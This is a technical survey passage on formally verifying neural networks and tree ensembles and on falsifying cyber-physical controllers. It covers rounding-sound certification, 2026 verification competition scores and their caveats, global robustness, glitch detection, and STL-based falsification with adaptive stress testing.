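A verifier can account for rounding in the running program by adding an allowance for the worst possible error. For a sum of n numbers, a standard bound on this error, valid for every order of addition, is about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. For 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³, it allows an error of up to 6, so the guaranteed range runs from −4 to 8 and includes both possible results. However, the range becomes very wide when large numbers cancel.

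Murray applied this idea to Lipschitz certificates. A network that rounds has no useful Lipschitz constant, because its outputs can jump by a rounding step between two almost identical inputs. The method therefore uses the constant L of the real-number network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the margin anywhere in the perturbation set. It certifies an input only if the margin exceeds L·ε by more than that bound, and it checks that no value can overflow.

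The extra requirement lowered certified accuracy only slightly on all of Murray's networks except the CIFAR-10 one, where measurements from a more precise run of the network recovered most of the loss. Certification still took milliseconds per image. By contrast, GPUPoly, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, made such a large allowance in 32-bit arithmetic that it proved almost nothing on four of five networks. However, Murray's method has been implemented only for fully connected ReLU networks and the ℓ2 norm, and the image networks in these tests had been trained to have small Lipschitz constants.

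The people who deploy a network can make it easier to verify by fixing the precision and order of every operation. Szász and colleagues expect that sound verification of running programs will need strong assumptions of this kind. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which makes rounding error simpler to bound. Either choice limits which hardware and speed optimisations the deployed network can use.

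### Verifying the software itself

General software verifiers analyse a program's code, including its floating-point operations, so they could in principle check exactly what will run. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. About one in five of their verdicts was wrong, a much worse record than most specialised tools had in the competition.

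The software verifiers couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Some also lacked full support for C's standard mathematical functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, but this helped very little. The tools were the versions from a 2024 competition, and earlier releases had improved considerably after the benchmark's first version appeared.

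### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could also write out its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. For the small network at radius 1, the case where both neurons are active needs only one line:

margin = 2.5 − 2·x1 = 0.5 + 2·(1 − x1).

Since x1 is at most 1, the last term can't be negative, so the margin is at least 0.5. A checker would confirm this identity in exact arithmetic, do the same for the other cases, and check that the cases cover the whole square. The check wouldn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or multipliers, so bugs and rounding errors in the search could no longer produce a false proof.

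But the proof can be very long, because it needs an entry for every finished case, and some of the searches described earlier involved more than a billion. A checked proof that assumes exact real-number arithmetic also doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network. Ladner and colleagues say that research on such proofs is growing and that requiring competitors to provide them is a long-term goal.

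### Formally verified certifiers

Another way to exclude bugs is to prove the certifier's code correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Lipschitz certification suits this approach because the final check is so short. Tobler and others did this for the certifier that Murray tested, but their proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers, so false certificates were still possible. Their certifier also uses exact fractions, which makes bounding the spectral norms of large networks very slow. Murray's version is orders of magnitude faster because it uses 64-bit arithmetic, and it tracks the rounding error so that it never underestimates a norm.

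Murray checked the mathematics of the new method with the proof assistant Rocq, assuming some standard facts about spectral norms. The certifier that produced the experimental results is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified, so a bug in it could still lead to a false certificate.

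## What current verifiers can and cannot prove

The broadest evidence of what verifiers can prove comes from the yearly competition. Ladner and colleagues report that thirteen tools entered the 2026 edition. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Most were local robustness problems, and the rest concerned applications such as aircraft controllers, power grids and database indexes.

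The tools ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Ten used a machine with a 24 GB graphics card, and three used a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics card. Organisers normally allowed six hours per benchmark, which left 20 seconds for each instance on a small sentence classifier and about 20 minutes for each on the largest image network.

On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a perfect total is 2,400. A tool whose penalties outweigh its correct answers scores zero on that benchmark.

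| Tool | Score | Credited proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
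| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, including every instance on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 it left open, 190 came from just five sets of image classifiers. Local robustness of image networks, the problem that started the field, is still where the best tool fails most often.

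### Vibecheck and SuperSimple

Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner's score. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers call "maybe new". More than half of the gap came from one benchmark of traffic-sign networks, where Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36.

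The result shows that two people with an AI agent can now rebuild most of the state of the art from published methods in a couple of months. But Bak had worked on verifiers for years, and his group's older tool, nnenum, finished eleventh, so the result isn't evidence that a newcomer could do the same.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, built SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs PGD, then linear bounds with fixed slopes, then linear bounds with optimised slopes, and stops if none of these settles the instance. It solved 46% of the instances. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate tools mainly add proofs. On a malware classification benchmark it solved 149 of 150 instances, which suggests that this benchmark can no longer distinguish good verifiers from simple ones.

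### What the scores hide

Every benchmark counts equally regardless of size, so one instance of cersyve, a control benchmark with 12 instances, counts as much as 90 instances of safeNLP, which has 1,080. Entering more benchmarks can also raise a tool's total. NNV finished two places above Bright, although Bright solved more instances and averaged 91 points on the 11 benchmarks it entered, while NNV averaged 60 on 19. NeuralSAT solved 89% of safeNLP but scored zero there because of penalties. Without them, it would have finished third.

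A tool's score also depends on other tools' results. ACT received credit for all 200 vision transformer instances, which lowered α,β-CROWN's score on that benchmark from 100 to 61.5, although ACT's credit is doubtful for the reasons in the previous section. A credited "holds" result isn't always backed by a proof. SobolBox's "holds" results aren't, and NNV and n2v include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees.

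The people who propose benchmarks choose instances for their difficulty, so the share of solved instances is not a certified accuracy. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that basic linear bounds could verify, which explains why SuperSimple proved nothing there. The team also removed easily verified images from the vision transformer benchmark. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites the networks in old instances so that stable neurons become unstable, which makes the proof harder without changing the function. A verifier that solves 80% of such a set could solve a much higher or lower share of ordinary test images.

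Teams can also prepare for particular benchmarks. At least 15 of the 24 have a date of 2024 or earlier in their names. According to Kaulen and colleagues, participants in the 2025 competition set their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public, but they could still tune them to the networks and the type of property. NNV's developers openly choose a different strategy for each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version and recommends the main one for other purposes. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning. Someone who runs one of these tools on a new network with default settings should expect worse results than the table shows, though nobody has measured how much worse.

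Six of the competition's nine organisers worked on a competing tool, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. The organisers publish the benchmarks, results and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the scoring, but the choice of problems reflects what this small community already works on. Ladner and colleagues' aims for future years include less tuning and stricter soundness checks.

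### Why parameter counts mislead

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 instances. This does not by itself show that verification has reached networks of practical size, because the instances vary in how much of the image may change, from a single value to all 150,528.

If only one input value can change, the perturbation set is a line segment, and few neurons are likely to switch along it. The rest of the network is then a fixed linear function, however many parameters it has. α,β-CROWN solved fifteen of the instances in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took it 1,051 to 1,103 seconds, close to the time limit, and no other tool solved more than one of those three.

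The table compares several benchmarks by size and by α,β-CROWN's results.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexample | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
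| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

Some networks with tens of millions of parameters are easy to verify because they have only two to five inputs. For example, five tools solved all the lattice instances. But PyRAT, which finished third overall, proved none of the 68 provable instances on a control benchmark whose network has only 275 parameters.

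The type of computation in a network also affects what can be proved. The traffic-sign networks round their internal values to +1 or −1, so small input changes can make those values jump. Nobody proved robustness for any instance of these networks, even at the smallest radius, one grey level.

### Transformers and language models

The two vision transformers have two and three layers, with three attention heads each, and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters. The transformers' designers deliberately kept them small and replaced layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation after training. Even so, at a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN failed to resolve 77 of the 200 instances within 100 seconds each. Vibecheck proved 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

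The competition provides no proof about any model that generates text. Its one language benchmark, safeNLP, covers only a small classifier that reads a language model's output. Research on larger models has begun. *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers, for example, covers zonotope-like relaxations for large GPT models. But the competition offers no evidence that current methods can scale from a 76,000-parameter transformer, which is still only partly verified at the smallest standard radius, to a language model with billions of parameters.

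### Do norm balls describe real changes?

A common objection is that norm balls leave out the changes that matter. If an image of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, a person sees the same pattern. But every pixel value has changed by the maximum amount, so the shifted image lies far outside any ball that verifiers use. A sticker on a road sign, a different camera angle or a reworded sentence also falls outside. The ball does contain countless patterns of faint noise that only a deliberate attacker would produce.

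A proof for a ball gives no protection against changes outside it, so the objection is partly correct. But this is an objection to the choice of perturbation set, and verifiers can handle others, including two kinds used in the competition. One is a box that encloses the realistic changes. The other uses a second network, placed in front of the classifier, to turn a few numbers, such as the strength of a distortion, into a changed image, and the verifier varies those numbers.

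MetaRoom uses the first construction for camera motion. Its networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object in images computed from a dense three-dimensional scan of a room. In each instance, a virtual camera moves slightly forwards and backwards or rotates slightly, and the perturbation set is the box between the lowest and highest values recorded for each pixel. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright each proved 93 of the 100 instances and found counterexamples for six.

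This does prove robustness to camera movement, but only to very small movements. The designers give ten micrometres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. Each proof would cover ten micrometres in either direction, so covering one centimetre of forward motion would take 500 proofs, and more if the camera may also turn. The box contains every image the camera could produce within that range, but it also contains images that no camera position produces, because it lets each pixel vary independently. A proof for the box therefore covers the camera motion, but a counterexample may be one of these impossible images.

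safeNLP applies the same idea to language. One of its two datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, which matters because EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose this. The other contains medical queries. The designers built each instance in four steps:

1. Take a sentence from the class that the classifier must detect.
2. Generate variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
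3. Convert every variant to a list of 30 numbers with Sentence-BERT, a language model that places sentences with similar meanings close together.
4. Draw the smallest box around these points, and try to prove that the classifier gives every point in it the right label.

Two tools settled all 1,080 instances. The property held in 418 and failed in 662, although the designers had trained the networks against attacks inside these boxes. As with MetaRoom, a failure may lie at a point that corresponds to no real sentence. The 418 proofs cover many rewordings of a sentence but not all, because the box covers only the variants that someone thought to generate, and a new paraphrase may land outside it. MetaRoom's proofs don't have this gap.

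In the second construction, used for sheared handwritten digits, a generator network produces the sheared image from the original and a short list of numbers. Six tools solved all 72 instances, 64 of them with proofs. These proofs cover only the images the generator can produce. The verifier cannot detect whether the generator produces unrealistic shears or misses some real ones.

Verifiers can handle realistic perturbation sets, and those with few dimensions can be easier to verify than norm balls. The remaining difficulty is showing that the set matches the perturbations that occur in practice, which no verifier can prove.

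### One input at a time

A proof of robustness at one input doesn't establish robustness at another, so certified accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee that any particular new input is robust. If future inputs come from the same source, a similar share of them should be robust, but certified accuracy doesn't show which ones.

One remedy is to run the verifier on each input as it arrives. This works even if an attacker has already altered the input. If the attacker changed x to x′ by at most ε, then x lies within ε of x′, so a proof that the prediction is constant within ε of x′ shows that the attack didn't change the prediction. The proof doesn't show that the prediction was correct. In the competition, α,β-CROWN also often needed 20 to 40 seconds for one TinyImageNet image, which is too slow for a moving car.

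Verifiers cannot prove local robustness at every possible input, because any classifier that uses at least two classes must change its output somewhere, and inputs right beside that boundary aren't robust at any useful radius. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of university admissions with a cut-off grade, where two applicants with almost the same grade can correctly receive different decisions.

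They also ran the verifier by Chen and colleagues on a published tree ensemble and found 258 robustness violations around 2,200 test points. In 35 cases, nearby training examples had different labels, so a change of prediction was to be expected. In 137 cases, the nearby examples all had the same label, so the violation looked like an error. The remaining 86 had too few neighbours to judge. About a fifth of the violations that could be judged therefore did not look like errors.

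### Global robustness of networks

A property over all inputs therefore has to limit something other than the predicted class. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call a network globally robust for ε and δ if, for every two inputs x and x′ in a given region with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, a chosen output differs by at most δ. They have in mind controllers such as adaptive cruise control, which should respond similarly to similar traffic.

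Neither input is fixed, so the verifier has to reason about two runs of the network at once. Bounding each run separately loses the fact that the inputs are close. Fukuda and colleagues instead follow the differences between the runs. Write dz for the difference between a neuron's two values before the ReLU and dh for the difference after it. ReLU never decreases and never has a slope above 1, so dh always lies between 0 and dz. If dz ranges from l to u with l < 0 < u, this gives the upper line

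dh ≤ u(dz − l)/(u − l),

which has the same form as the upper line for a single ReLU.

For example, the small network from the first section has margin 2.5 − h1 − h2. If two inputs are within ε = 0.1 of each other, dz1 and dz2 both range from −0.2 to 0.2, so each dh is at most dz/2 + 0.1. Adding the two bounds gives dx1 + 0.2, where dx1 is the difference in the first input coordinate. Since dx1 is at most 0.1, the margin falls by at most 0.3.

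Splitting on the sign of a difference tightens the bound. If dz1 ≤ 0, then dh1 ≤ 0 and the total is at most 0.2. If both differences are positive, the total is at most dz1 + dz2 = 2·dx1, which is at most 0.2. In the remaining case, dz1 > 0 and dz2 ≤ 0, so only dh1 can be positive, and it is at most 0.2. In all three cases, the margin therefore falls by at most 0.2. This bound is exact because moving from (0.5, 0) to (0.6, 0) lowers the margin by 0.2.

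Such a result also gives local proofs. Every input of the small network with a margin above 0.2 is robust at radius 0.1, with no further verification. A Lipschitz constant gives the same kind of certificate, but a bound on differences at one chosen ε can be tighter because it only has to hold for inputs at that distance.

Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, splits on these differences instead of on individual neurons. On a tiny example network, splitting one neuron left the output difference bounded by −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting one difference raised the lower bound to −0.067. On 817 problems with ACAS Xu, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, SABRE solved more in less time than methods that split individual neurons.

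SABRE is incomplete, so some problems will remain unresolved no matter how much time it has. Even when the sign of dz is known, dh can be anything between 0 and dz, depending on whether the neuron is active in each run, and SABRE doesn't split on that.

The competition's file format couldn't express properties that compare two runs of one network until VNN-LIB 2.0 arrived in 2026. One new benchmark tests whether the ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that raising an input never moves an output in the wrong direction. Four tools found counterexamples for all 50 instances.

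### Sensitivity and glitches in tree ensembles

Because the output of a tree ensemble jumps at thresholds, researchers have looked for global properties that suit jumps better.

A tree ensemble is sensitive to a chosen set of features, such as age or gender, if two inputs that differ only in those features can produce outputs more than a set gap apart. Such a pair is evidence of unfair treatment if the chosen features should not matter. Unlike a local robustness check, a sensitivity check searches the whole input space. Deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-hard.

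Earlier tools only reported whether a model has at least one pair of inputs that differ only in chosen features but whose outputs differ by more than a given gap. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) argue that we learn little about the model from one pair, and they count the affected regions instead. Each region is a box of inputs with the same output. A box counts as sensitive if changing only the chosen features, across a limited number of thresholds, leads to another box whose output differs by more than the gap.

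In the two-tree example, the output is 1 for x up to 0.3, 4 from there up to 0.6, and 1 above that. Suppose x is the chosen feature, the gap is 2, and the change is allowed to cross one threshold. Then all three boxes are sensitive, because each has a neighbour whose output differs by 3. With a gap of 3, none of them is sensitive. The sum is positive in all three boxes, so the class never changes, which shows that a box can be sensitive in this sense without any change in the decision.

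Naik and colleagues' tool, XCount, divides the counting problem into parts, solves them separately and estimates the total, correcting for boxes counted in more than one part. The estimate's error stays within a chosen limit with a chosen probability. On 3,194 instances with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, XCount was about ten times faster than general-purpose counting tools. Regularisation, which discourages overly complex trees during training, reduced the count. The count is a limited measure of harm because a tiny box that no real applicant falls into counts as much as one that contains thousands.

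Chandra and colleagues look for a more specific fault, called a glitch, in which the output goes up and then down, or down and then up, as a single feature rises over a short range. For example, a model might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. A cut-off can hardly explain this, because it would change the decision only once.

They define the size of a glitch as the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer points. In the two-tree example, the output jumps up by 3 and back down by 3 between 0.3 and just above 0.6, which is a glitch of size 3/0.3 = 10. The ensemble is still locally robust at x = 0.4 with ε = 0.3, as an earlier section showed.

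For a model with Lipschitz constant L, no glitch can be larger than L/2, because at least one of the jumps must occur within half the distance. Tree ensembles have no finite L, so this bound does not apply to them. Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch of a given size is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4.

Chandra and colleagues found that a breast cancer detection model's predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. Their tool, Vikriti, searches for such glitches by solving a mixed-integer program or an SMT query. It found glitches in almost every published model they examined, and in most cases it could handle models with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 in about an hour and a half. These glitches may lie far from any realistic input, so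 finding one is a reason to inspect the model there but is not yet evidence of harm.

### Standards and aviation

ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard, covers how to select and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Following it can make the evidence more orderly, but a proof's relevance still depends on the inputs, perturbation set and radius that people choose.

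In the competition report, the manufacturer Collins Aerospace explains that aviation certification authorities require high-assurance design and verification for safety-critical aircraft functions. It considers checking correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a trained model has no unintended behaviour. In 2023 the company and EASA, the European aviation regulator, published a joint technical report on using formal methods for this purpose.

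The company's benchmark has three small networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component from recent sensor readings. Some properties allow 2 to 16 readings to change by 5% to 40% and limit how much the prediction can change. Others require the prediction to move in the right direction as readings change. Seven tools solved all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for the other 17.

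Those two kinds of property apply around points picked at random from test data, so they cover a sample of flight conditions. A third kind covers whole ranges of readings and doesn't depend on the choice of test points. If the readings lie within given limits, the predicted life must lie within limits of its own. This is closer to a requirement an engineer would write.

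## Searching for violating trajectories of a system over time, and how this differs

Local robustness is a property of one prediction. A controller, such as the software that brakes a car, makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes what it will measure next. Such a system therefore has to be judged by its trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through over time. Falsification is the search for a trajectory that violates a requirement, for example a run in which the car hits an obstacle. Finding one proves that the requirement can be violated, at least in the simulated system, but a search that finds none does not prove that the system is safe.

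### The search, step by step

For example, a car drives towards an obstacle at 2 m per step. Before each step, its controller measures the distance to the obstacle and brakes if the reading is below 4 m. The car needs 3 m to stop. It starts between 9.2 m and 9.9 m away, and each reading may be off by up to 0.3 m in either direction. The requirement is that the distance always stays above 0.

A falsifier works as follows:

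1. Choose an initial state and a disturbance sequence. Here these are a starting distance and one measurement error per step.
2. Run the simulator, which returns the distance at every step.
3. Compute a score for how close the run came to violating the requirement. For "always keep the distance above 0", the score is the smallest distance during the run.
4. If the score is negative, stop and report the run as a violation.
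5. Otherwise, let an optimiser use the scores so far to choose the next start and errors, and return to the second step. Give up when the simulation budget runs out.

Three runs of the car show how the score behaves.

| Start | Error in the fourth reading | Distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 m | none | 9.2, 7.2, 5.2, 3.2, stops at 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 9.8 m | none | 9.8, 7.8, 5.8, 3.8, stops at 0.8 | 0.8 |
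| 9.8 m | +0.2 m | 9.8, 7.8, 5.8, 3.8, 1.8, crash | −1.2 |

In the last run, the controller reads 3.8 m as 4.0 m and drives on for one step too many. The score of −1.2 means the car is 1.2 m short of the room it needs.

Minimising the score can also move the search away from the crashes. Without errors, the score equals the starting distance minus 9, so an optimiser that only ever lowers the score moves the start to 9.2 m and gets stuck there, where no error within the limit causes a crash. All the crashes begin at 9.7 m or more, where the score without errors is higher. Uniform random sampling finds a crash in about one run in 21, so ten random runs find none about 61% of the time.

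### Signal temporal logic and its score

Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a limit, and its operators combine these statements over stated periods. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules for scoring a run:

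| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | the value of h at that moment |
| not A | minus the score of A |
| A and B | the lower of the two scores |
| always A, during a period | the lowest score of A in that period |
| eventually A, during a period | the highest score of A in that period |
| A until B | the best moment for B, scored as the lower of B's score then and A's lowest score up to then |

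Other connectives follow from these. For example, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so its score is the larger of B's score and the negative of A's score.

The falsification literature calls this score "robustness", but it differs from local robustness because it describes only a single completed run. The run from 9.8 m without errors scores 0.8, so the requirement would still hold if every recorded distance were 0.7 m shorter. Yet with an error of 0.2 m in one reading, a run from the same start ends in a crash. A high score therefore does not show that slightly different inputs lead to similar runs.

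A standard test problem simulates a car with an automatic transmission for 50 seconds. To keep the search finite, the falsifier sets the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments and the brake at three, and interpolates between them, so ten numbers determine the inputs for each run. One requirement is that the speed never exceeds 120 in the first 20 seconds. With full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 in that period, for a score of about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, which violates the requirement and gives a score of about −0.2.

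Requirements that mix quantities can be harder to falsify. Another requirement for the same car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 50 for the first 8. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,100 and the speed at 60. The engine part scores 100 and the speed part −10, and the overall score is the higher of the two, 100. It would be 100 at any speed, so the score doesn't guide the optimiser on speed until the engine is below its limit. Requirements about gears cause a different problem because gears are whole numbers, so many different inputs give the same score.

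### S-TaLiRo, Breach and the 2026 competition

S-TaLiRo and Breach, two long-established falsification toolboxes, run simulations, score them against temporal-logic formulas and search for lower scores. S-TaLiRo's optimisers include simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse run to escape local minima like the one at 9.2 m.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes many newer tools that build on these two. The eight entrants in that year's falsification competition include Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo. ARIsTEO uses S-TaLiRo to search a fast approximation of the simulator, then tests what it finds on the real simulator. ATheNA combines S-TaLiRo's score with a second score that an engineer writes for each problem. ForeSee, built on Breach, handles mixed quantities by choosing which part of the formula to work on at each stage.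 CRLFal trains a reinforcement learning agent to cause violations, and GLLMPro uses a large language model to suggest promising inputs.

Each tool had ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The table gives the number of successful trials and, in brackets, the average number of simulations they took. It covers three requirements for the transmission model, with inputs that stay constant for at least five seconds at a time.

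| Tool | Speed below 120 | Engine below 4,750 for 10 s | Speed below 50 if engine below 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 10 (19) | 10 (472) |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 10 (22) | 4 (982) |
| ATheNA | 0 | 10 (83) | 9 (294) |
| CRLFal | 10 (31) | 10 (21) | 10 (53) |
| ForeSee | 8 (473) | 7 (52) | 10 (252) |
| GLLMPro | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 9 (317) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 5 (1,132) | 10 (14) | 6 (782) |

The table shows why the organisers did not name a winner. Random sampling never found a run that broke the speed limit of 120, but it did better than several optimisers on the third requirement. The tools also worked under different conditions. CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations, and Ψ-TaLiRo shared one budget among all the requirements for a model.

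GLLMPro needed only one simulation to break the speed limit because its language model could infer the answer from the names of the inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues measured this effect with their own tool. When they gave a small language model only numbered inputs and scores, it needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one trial out of ten. When they added the requirement and names such as "throttle" and "brake", it needed 1.4 simulations on average and never failed. With a larger model, the tool came first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements compared with the 2025 competition's results. But it never falsified two of the four gear requirements, where the score has plateaus and the names help less. These test problems have been public for years, so the models may also have seen them in training.

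A search can fail to find a violation even when one exists. In the steam condenser model, for example, the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a run. No tool found a violation in 2026. A tool called FReaK, which did not enter that year, had found one in all ten trials a year earlier, after 45 simulations on average, according to the results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reproduce.

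When a search finds no violation, some tools estimate what share of all inputs violate the requirement. Part-X, an algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo, was the only one to report such estimates in 2026, and they do not look reliable. For one gear requirement, it found violations in all ten trials but estimated the violating share as exactly zero, with 95% confidence. Random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to violate the same requirement, which suggests a share of about 1%. Khandait and colleagues published the estimates without analysing them in depth.

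### Adaptive stress testing

In many systems, some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane too late for any controller to avoid a crash. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure, instead of the one with the lowest score. Their method needs a probability model for the disturbances, and it calculates the probability of a sequence by multiplying the probabilities of its steps.

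A reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances and receives these rewards:

- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance
- at the end of a run that fails, a fixed bonus
- at the end of any other run, minus the distance by which it missed a failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The last reward guides the agent towards a failure, and once the agent has found one, it can only improve its total by making the failure more likely. In the car example, every crash from 9.8 m has a score of −1.2, whether the fourth reading is off by 0.2 m or 0.3 m, so ordinary falsification does not distinguish between the two errors. If small errors are more likely than large ones, adaptive stress testing favours an error of 0.2 m in that reading and none in the others.

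Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, so the agent chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and could return to any earlier point by replaying the same seeds. In each simulated encounter, two aircraft carried the system, and the pilots followed its first instruction after a five-second delay. The agent controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

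The agent searched 100 encounters, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found a near collision in 18. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other. In others, a pilot first flew against the instruction and then obeyed it, which pilots rarely do.

The 18% is not an accident rate, because the agent chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause near collisions. In a separate set of about six million simulated encounters, another version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about one in 5,700. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues state they can't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search missed one.

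Other researchers have used the method on different vehicles. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than the tree search Lee and colleagues had used, and found them more efficiently.

### How the two tasks differ

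| | Local robustness verification | Falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Object | one trained model | a whole system, including the controller and its surroundings |
| What the adversary chooses | one changed input | an initial state and a disturbance at every step |
| Property | the prediction stays the same | the run meets a requirement |
| Search space | all points near one input | all allowed runs, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of steps |
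| What the tool needs | the model's weights or trees | a simulator it can run |
| Success | a proof for every allowed change, or a counterexample | one violating run |
| Failure | "unknown" | no violation found, and safety still open |

The table combines two distinctions that are easy to confuse. One is between proving and searching, and the other is between a single input and a run over time. PGD is also a search, so its failure proves no more than a falsifier's does. All four combinations exist:

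| | One input | A run over time |
|---|---|---|
| Search | PGD and other adversarial attacks | S-TaLiRo, Breach, adaptive stress testing |
| Proof | local robustness verifiers | closed-loop reachability, safety certificates |

A falsifier can test almost anything that runs, including compiled software, because it only needs the outcome of each run. A proof about a system's behavior over time needs equations for the whole system, so researchers often have to simplify the system or analyze only part of it. In both cases, the result applies to the simulator or the equations, which may differ from the real system.

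### Robust decisions that crash, and fragile ones that do not

Proving that every decision is locally robust does not prove that a system is safe. The car is an example if its controller instead brakes only below 2 m and the car starts at 9 m.

| Distance | Decision | Distance from the 2 m threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m | drive on | 7 m |
| 7 m | drive on | 5 m |
| 5 m | drive on | 3 m |
| 3 m | drive on | 1 m |
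| 1 m | brake | 1 m |

A measurement error of up to 0.5 m doesn't change any of these decisions, so a verifier would prove all five robust at that radius. But the car needs 3 m to stop and starts braking with 1 m left, so it crashes even if every reading is perfect. Local robustness only compares a decision with the decisions at nearby inputs, so checking it can't reveal that all of them are wrong.

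A system can also be safe when one of its decisions is not robust. Suppose the car starts 8.5 m from the obstacle, the controller brakes when the measured distance is below 6 m, and measurements are off by up to 0.9 m. At 8.5 m, every possible reading is at least 7.6 m, so the car drives on to 6.5 m. There the reading can be from 5.6 m to 7.4 m, so the error can change the decision. If the car brakes, it stops 3.5 m from the obstacle. If it drives on, it reaches 4.5 m, where every possible reading is below 6 m, so it brakes and stops at 1.5 m. Every run is safe, but a robustness verifier would correctly report a counterexample at 6.5 m.

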